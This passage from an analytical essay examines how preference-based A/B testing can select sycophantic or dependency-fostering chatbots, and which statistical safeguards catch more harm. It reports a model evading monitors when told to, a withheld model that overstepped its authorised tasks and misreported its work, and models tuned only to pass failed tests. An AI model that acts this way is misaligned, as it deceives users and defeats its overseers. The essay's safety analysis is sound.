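The appeal of sycophancy may last longer. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* also reports a three-week trial with 1,364 people in the US. Some had 12 conversations about personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, and a control group had none. The researchers chose situations in which the user had done, or was considering, something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

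From the start, people felt better understood by the sycophantic version than by the neutral one, and the gap grew even though the chatbot remembered nothing between conversations. They also consistently found the sycophantic version more helpful. A company that extended its preference test from one day to three weeks would have had even more reason to choose the sycophantic model.

By then, however, people who used it were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, averaging 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They were also nearly as willing to ask the chatbot for personal advice as close friends and family.

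The drop in social satisfaction is fairly weak evidence of harm. The researchers had planned to measure it, but only as an exploratory outcome. Of their four primary outcomes, only the preference for advice from AI changed significantly. People in the sycophantic group did not spend less time with others, feel less understood by them or become less intellectually humble, and their mood was no worse. The drop in satisfaction could be an early sign of something more serious, or it could stay small or disappear.

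The two trials had conflicting results on whether people feel better understood over time. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, this feeling declined with every version, and fastest with the relationship-seeking ones. The trials differed in their models, topics and countries, so it is hard to say why the results conflict. With mixed results, a company can't assume that every pleasing trait wears off.

### When a longer test is enough

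A longer test with the same metrics will catch harms that users dislike, provided it lasts long enough for users to notice them and they blame the chatbot. If a model gives confident advice that fails a month later, or has a personality that charms people for a week and then irritates them, return visits and ratings should fall. But someone who loses a friend after following the chatbot's advice may blame the friend instead.

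A longer test can lead to a worse choice if the harm itself keeps people coming back. Suppose candidate A helps people solve their problems, so the share of new users who are active falls from 60% in the first week to 40% in the eighth. Candidate B makes people dependent, and its share falls only from 55% to 50%. A one-week test would pick A, but a test that compared activity in week eight would pick B.

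Catching that kind of harm requires a different measure, such as a questionnaire on wellbeing, loneliness or how hard it would be to stop using the chatbot. The company also has to wait several weeks before giving it, because a questionnaire after one conversation would have missed the increased interest in AI companionship that Kirk and colleagues found.

The number of users need not be a problem for common effects. For a difference of $d$ standard deviations, 80% power at the 5% level takes about

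$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

users per arm. The drop in social satisfaction was 0.2 standard deviations, which would take about 390 completed questionnaires in each arm. Differences between real candidates are probably much smaller. Cunningham and colleagues report that even large changes to social media ranking typically move wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations, and detecting a difference of 0.05 would take about 6,300 questionnaires per arm. For 0.02 it would be about 39,000. A large company could manage that, though a severe harm to one user in 10,000 would barely change the average and would need the far larger samples that rare outcomes require.

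The company would also have to reach people who have stopped using the product. Someone who got bored and someone who went into hospital may look the same in its logs. If the company surveys only active users, a candidate model could appear to improve wellbeing because the people it harmed had left.

Frequent updates make long-term harm even harder to measure. A user who becomes dependent over six months may have talked to several versions, none of which was in use long enough to cause the problem alone. Sigerson and colleagues list such changing treatments among the unsolved problems of long-term testing. To measure the combined effect of the updates, a company would have to keep some users on an older version for months.

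By the time these harms appear, the product may also have changed what its users want. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people who felt more separation distress were more interested in AI companionship afterwards, especially if they had used a relationship-seeking version. If using a warm model for months makes people want warm models, the next warm candidate will start its A/B test with an advantage.

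## Ways of choosing that catch more harm

A company can keep using A/B tests and still release fewer harmful models if it changes what a candidate must pass before release and continues checking afterwards. The table lists six ways to do this. Each addresses a different failure, so a company that adopts only one will still miss a lot of harm.

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Main cost | What it leaves |
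|---|---|---|---|
| Retesting the winner on new users | Luck in the first test | Many more users | Harm that users like |
| Non-inferiority tests on guardrails | Tests too small to show harm | Larger tests | Harms with no metric |
| Tests on high-risk conversations | Harms too rare for an A/B test | Collecting and grading sensitive conversations | Harms nobody thought to look for |
| Expert veto | Faults with no metric yet | Good models rejected by mistake | Rare or slow harms |
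| Long holdouts | Slow harms that build up over several releases | Some users stay on an old model for months | Which release did the damage |
| Monitoring after release | Rare or unexpected harms | Computing and false alarms | Harm done before the company reacts |

### Retesting the winner

The company can require the winner to pass a second test on new users before release. It decides in advance how large a gain the winner must show in that test, and keeps the current model if the gain is smaller.

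Confirming a small gain takes many users. In the earlier example with 20 candidates and 9,600 users for each, the winner's true return rate was 40.66% on average. If the current model's rate is 40%, the second test needs about 87,000 users per arm for 80% power, or about 173,000 in total. That is nearly as many as the 192,000 users who tried the candidates in the first test.

The two tests therefore compete for users. Xu, Qian and Gao (2025), in *MUSE*, study the best way to divide a fixed number of users among two candidates and a control. Spreading users fairly evenly over the candidates makes a wrong choice less likely, while putting more of them on the likely winner gives a more precise estimate of its effect. They minimise the sum

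$$\Delta^2 \times P(\text{wrong choice}) + \text{variance of the winner's estimated effect},$$

where $\Delta$ is the true difference between the candidates. When the candidates are nearly equal, a wrong choice costs little, and precision matters more.

A larger test also lets a company rely less on quick measures. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) describes a method that Netflix uses to combine a sensitive proxy, such as engagement, with the outcome it wants, such as keeping subscribers. That outcome moves too little for small tests to detect. In the paper's main simulation, the formula puts about 93% of the weight on the proxy with 1,000 users per arm but only 11% with 20,000, though the exact shares depend on the units of the two measures. Chou concludes that a company with a poor proxy should run fewer and larger tests. This is probably good advice for a chatbot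 company that cares about wellbeing and measures return visits.

Retesting would probably not have stopped HH, since users seem to have really preferred it.

### Non-inferiority tests

Suppose 3% of the current model's users get at least one seriously sycophantic answer in a test week, and the company will accept a rise of at most 0.3 percentage points (the non-inferiority margin). With 10,000 users per arm, the difference between the two arms' rates has a standard error of 0.24 points.

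A candidate with a measured rate of 3.3% would pass an ordinary guardrail, because a rise of 0.3 points is not statistically significant in a test of this size. It would pass a non-inferiority test only if its measured rise plus 1.645 standard errors were less than 0.3 points. That sum is 0.7 points, so it fails. Even a candidate with no measured rise would fail, because its sum would be 0.4 points.

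With 40,000 users per arm, the standard error falls to 0.12 points, and candidates pass if their measured rise is below about 0.1 points. A candidate that is truly no worse than the current model then passes 80% of the time, and one that is truly 0.3 points worse passes 5% of the time. Under this rule, a small test makes a model harder to launch, so the product team has a reason to run a large test.

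Someone still has to choose the margin, which means judging how much harm is acceptable. In a product with 800 million weekly users, even a rise of 0.3 percentage points amounts to 2.4 million people.

### Spotify's rule and the need for power

Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, set out the rule that Spotify uses when a test has several metrics. Spotify's system recommends launching a change only if:

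1. at least one success metric is significantly better;
2. every guardrail metric passes a non-inferiority test;
3. no metric is significantly worse;
4. no check on the experiment itself fails, such as a check that each arm received its planned share of users.

In their example, a change meant to increase music listening must not reduce podcast listening by more than the margin or significantly increase the share of users whose app crashes. The third condition matters most in very large tests, because they can clearly show that a metric has got worse, even by less than the margin.

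Spotify applies a Bonferroni correction to the success metrics, because each added metric gives a useless change another chance to look good. Guardrails don't need this correction, because a candidate that is too harmful on one guardrail has at most a 5% chance of passing it, and therefore at most a 5% chance of passing them all.

The danger with many guardrails is that good candidates fail. If a harmless candidate has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent guardrails, it passes all ten only $0.8^{10} \approx 11\%$ of the time. For overall power of $1-\beta$ with $G$ guardrails, each test needs power of

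$$1-\frac{\beta}{G+1},$$

where the extra 1 allows for the success metrics. (Conditions 3 and 4 require a little more.) With ten guardrails and a target of 80%, each test needs about 98% power. In the sycophancy example this takes about 90,000 users per arm instead of 40,000.

A stricter significance level would make the problem worse. If the company tested each guardrail at the 0.5% level with 40,000 users per arm, a harmless candidate would pass any one guardrail 46% of the time and all ten about once in 2,000 tests.

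Schultzberg and colleagues' guarantees apply to testing one change against one control group. If a company tested 20 candidates that were all worse than the control by exactly the margin, the chance that at least one would pass a given guardrail would be about 34%, even allowing for their shared control. The company should therefore repeat the guardrail tests when it retests the winner.

### How small declines add up

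Several releases can each pass a non-inferiority test and together make the product much worse. Suppose the company compares each candidate with the previous release, using a margin of 0.3 percentage points, and each candidate truly raises the share of users who get a seriously sycophantic answer by 0.1 points. With 40,000 users per arm, each candidate passes about half the time. After ten such releases, the share has risen from 3% to 4%.

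Comparing every candidate with the same fixed version prevents this. If the reference is at 3%, a candidate at 3.1% still passes about half the time, but the pass rate falls to about 20% at 3.2%, 5% at 3.3%, and less than 1% at 3.4%. The company can replace the reference when it releases a safer model, but should never replace it with a less safe one.

The reference model has to be good, and GG would have been a poor choice because it was already sycophantic. The company also has to keep that old model running, and including it in A/B tests gives some users outdated answers. Testing on a fixed set of prompts instead avoids this, but the company has to grade both models' answers in the same way.

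Readers can't easily detect this kind of drift from OpenAI's published scores. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on a model released that September, warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable, because policies, graders and test sets change. The card mostly compares the model with the latest versions of its recent predecessors.

### Testing where harm is likely

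Tests on high-risk conversations can detect harms that an A/B test is too small to find. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 involves a possible delusion, and the current model handles 20% of these badly while a candidate handles 30% badly. In ordinary traffic, bad answers would rise only from 0.02% to 0.03% of conversations, and detecting this would take about 390,000 conversations with each model. If the company tests only conversations that involve possible delusions, it needs about 290 for each model.

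The company can still estimate how often bad answers would occur in normal use. It samples each type of conversation at random, finds the rate of bad answers $\hat{p}_h$ for type $h$, and weights it by that type's share of real traffic, $W_h$:

$$\hat{p} = \sum_h W_h\,\hat{p}_h.$$

OpenAI's main safety benchmarks cannot give such an estimate, because OpenAI built them around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well.

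Choosing test cases like this can also make a new model look safer than it is. Two equally safe models might each fail on 10% of prompts and share half of those failures. On a test made up only of prompts that the old model fails, the old model would score 0% and the new one 50%. The bias in OpenAI's benchmarks is probably smaller, since they draw on the failures of more than one model. A company could avoid this bias if it chose prompts by subject, before seeing any model's answers.

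Logged conversations are also limited because the old model shaped everything before the candidate takes over. A warmer candidate might have led the user somewhere quite different over 50 messages. Simulated users can help with this, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a safety report on two other models, lists mental-health tests that use them. But simulated users may not react as real ones do.

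### How harmful models get past a screen

A company that screens out most harmful candidates can still have a substantial chance of releasing one, because of how it chooses among the candidates that pass. Suppose one candidate in five is harmful, and the screen rejects 80% of the harmful candidates and 10% of the harmless ones. Out of 100 candidates, 4 harmful and 72 harmless ones pass, so the harmful share of those that pass is $q = 4/76$, or about 5.3%.

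The company then runs a user test on 20 survivors and releases the one that people like best. Suppose preference scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and harmful candidates score 1 point higher on average. The chance that the winner is harmful is

$$20q\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \varphi(x-1)\,\big[(1-q)\Phi(x)+q\,\Phi(x-1)\big]^{19}\,dx.$$

The expression in square brackets is the probability that any one rival scores below $x$. Numerical integration gives about a 21% chance that the chosen model is harmful, four times the harmful share among the survivors. The company would have faced about the same risk by picking a candidate at random, with no screen or user test. The screen still helps a lot, because without it the best-liked of 20 would be harmful 58% of the time.

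Reducing the number of finalists from 20 to five would lower the risk of choosing a harmful candidate to about 12%. A screen that caught 95% of harmful candidates and still rejected 10% of the others would help more, lowering the risk to 6% even with 20 finalists.

A company may have to reject more harmless candidates to catch more harmful ones, but this can be worthwhile. Suppose it starts with 26 candidates, and a stricter screen catches 95% of the harmful ones but also rejects half of the harmless ones. About 11 candidates survive instead of 20, and the chance that the winner is harmful falls from 21% to 8%. The best harmless survivor's expected score falls by only about 0.28 standard deviations, because the expected best score rises slowly as candidates are added.

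Screening the winner a second time also works well. If the second screen is as accurate as the first and makes independent mistakes, a winner that passes has about a 6% chance of being harmful, down from 21%. The second screen would reject about a quarter of winners, and two-thirds of those would be harmful. Making the mistakes independent is hard, because a second run of the same prompts would miss many of the same faults.

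### Expert veto

People who use a model freely can provide a second check, because they make different mistakes than evaluations do. OpenAI's Model Behavior team tried HH this way and noticed something the company's evaluations had not measured, but the team could not stop the launch.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group can give advice but has no veto. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, the group recommends safeguards, company leaders can approve or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions. A company that wanted to give testers a veto would have to say who can overrule them. It should also ask for their verdict before they see the user results, so that a popular model doesn't get an easier review.

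A veto can also weaken if the company keeps submitting new versions. If testers wrongly pass a harmful model 20% of the time and the company sends them five harmful versions in turn, there is a 67% chance that they pass at least one, assuming their mistakes are independent. The company should therefore count how many versions its testers have rejected.

Testers also see too few conversations to find rare faults. If a fault occurs in one conversation in 1,000, a team that has 300 conversations with the model has only a 26% chance of seeing it.

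### Holdouts and monitoring

A company can measure the combined effect of several updates by keeping a holdout, a randomly chosen group of users who stay on an older version for months.

The company can't delay each release until the holdout ends, but it can use the results to decide whether to go ahead with later ones. For example, it could decide in advance to pause releases if people on the newer versions report lower wellbeing than the holdout by more than a set margin, and to resume only when it finds out why. Detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations requires 6,300 completed questionnaires from the holdout, so if one person in five responds, the holdout needs about 32,000 users.

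Users in the holdout group miss out on improvements for months. The company also can't leave them with a model it knows is dangerous, and every safety fix it gives them makes the comparison less clean. If the comparison reveals harm, the company still has to work out which release caused it. It could narrow this down by starting a new holdout group every month or two.

Monitoring after release covers far more people than any test. If a company with 800 million weekly users first releases a model to a random 1%, it has 8 million people to compare with the rest. In the earlier example, if a model raised signs of psychosis or mania by a quarter, about 1,400 more people a week would show them at this stage, compared with 140,000 after a full release. HH's rollout took about a day, which left almost no time to stop it. A company is also more likely to act on a bad result if it has decided beforehand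 what would trigger a rollback.

OpenAI now monitors GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever outside users have it use tools. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%. This kind of monitoring is meant to catch a model taking actions it shouldn't, and might not detect that a user is becoming dependent on the model.

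Monitors can fail in the same way as screens. If a company rejects every candidate that a monitor flags, any harmful ones that remain will tend to be those the monitor can't catch. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when told to. These results do not show that rejecting flagged candidates made Astra harder to monitor.

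### What OpenAI does in 2026

OpenAI's rules for blocking a model are now stricter and take effect before customers see it. Astra models must pass alignment evaluations before employees can use them, then go through a period of restricted use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, also describes alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use.

These rules focus on different problems from HH's. The alignment chapter of the GPT-6 Astra card covers, for example, whether the model obeys restrictions, deceives users or behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for managing "the most serious risks from advanced AI systems".

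OpenAI tests for emotional reliance. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced benchmarks for it. The Astra card reports scores for users under 18, on which the model did better than GPT-5.6 Sol. The card also says the model should not encourage dependent relationships with users of any age.

OpenAI promised in May 2025 to test for sycophancy before releases, but sycophancy is harder to find in the published results. It doesn't appear in any heading in the card's chapters on safety, health, hallucinations and alignment. OpenAI may run such a test without giving it a heading, but readers can't look up the score and compare it with earlier models' scores.

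### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its results on alignment tests. The model was due in October and was expected to power ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, according to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026). It had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which covered whether it stayed within its authorised tasks and how it reported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar".

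Press reports differ on whether OpenAI withheld the model for good. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, says OpenAI confirmed it would not release the model, while Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, calls it a delay. OpenAI moved on to another version and published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November.

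The new model had also become more persistent in completing tasks, and Beaumont reports that OpenAI had to balance this against its unauthorised behaviour. Users would probably like a model that keeps going until the job is done, but it might also be more likely to ignore a limit that stops it from finishing. An A/B test that counted completed tasks could therefore have favoured GPT-6.1 Astra for a trait that may have made it unsafe.

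OpenAI handled GPT-6.1 Astra very differently from HH. But OpenAI already had tests for the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra and treated them as serious, so the decision is only weak evidence that the company would hold back a popular model because it was sycophantic or made people dependent.

Repeatedly adjusting a model until it passes a test it failed may fix the fault, or may fix only the model's behaviour on that test. New tests help show which has happened, and OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra identifies which of its alignment evaluations the company built after training the model. The card also warns that the absence of observed failures does not prove the model reliable in other settings.

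Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not make it. An outside body would be under less pressure to launch. But it would need access to the losing candidates and the user data, or it would see only the model the company had already chosen.

### Delay, choice and taste

Extra tests keep people on an older model for longer, which does harm if the new one is better or safer. A slower process would have delayed the GPT-5 update that improved responses to people in distress, for example. Tests on fixed prompts can be quick, though, and a holdout runs alongside normal releases. Retesting the winner and releasing it in stages take longer, so a company might skip them for an urgent safety fix.

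In the LessWrong post *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes a compulsory delay. Developers would file a fingerprint of each new checkpoint with an auditor, then wait at least ten days before using it internally for anything but safety testing. The rule would apply only to models substantially more capable than those that had already completed the wait, and the auditor could waive it in an emergency. The post rejects a stricter version that would also block training of the next checkpoint, partly because it would give developers a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing.

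A harder objection is that these remedies keep adults from having a model they like. Someone may know that a chatbot flatters them and enjoy it anyway. This is a good argument for allowing warmth, since warmer models had almost no average effect on emotional health in Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial, though they did increase attachment. It is a much weaker argument for allowing a model that confirms delusions, because the user doesn't know the belief is false, or one that turns users against their families, because the families never consented. A company could let adults choose a warmer style and still apply the same limits on those harms.

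Guardrails can also protect users from too much caution. OpenAI tests whether its models refuse legitimate requests, and says GPT-6 Astra does this less than earlier models and adds fewer judgemental caveats. OpenAI also sets stricter limits for users under 18 than for adults in some areas, including emotional reliance.

Giving experts a veto could also replace users' judgement with the taste of a few employees. Testers at an AI company may dislike harmless emoji or chattiness, and even the clinicians who rated mental-health responses for OpenAI often disagreed with one another. One safeguard is to let testers pause a launch but require them to say what is wrong, so that the company can try to measure it, as the GitHub Copilot teams did with misplaced code. OpenAI could have written prompts to test the complaint that HH validated users too much, and run them on HH, GG and the other finalists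 before deciding.
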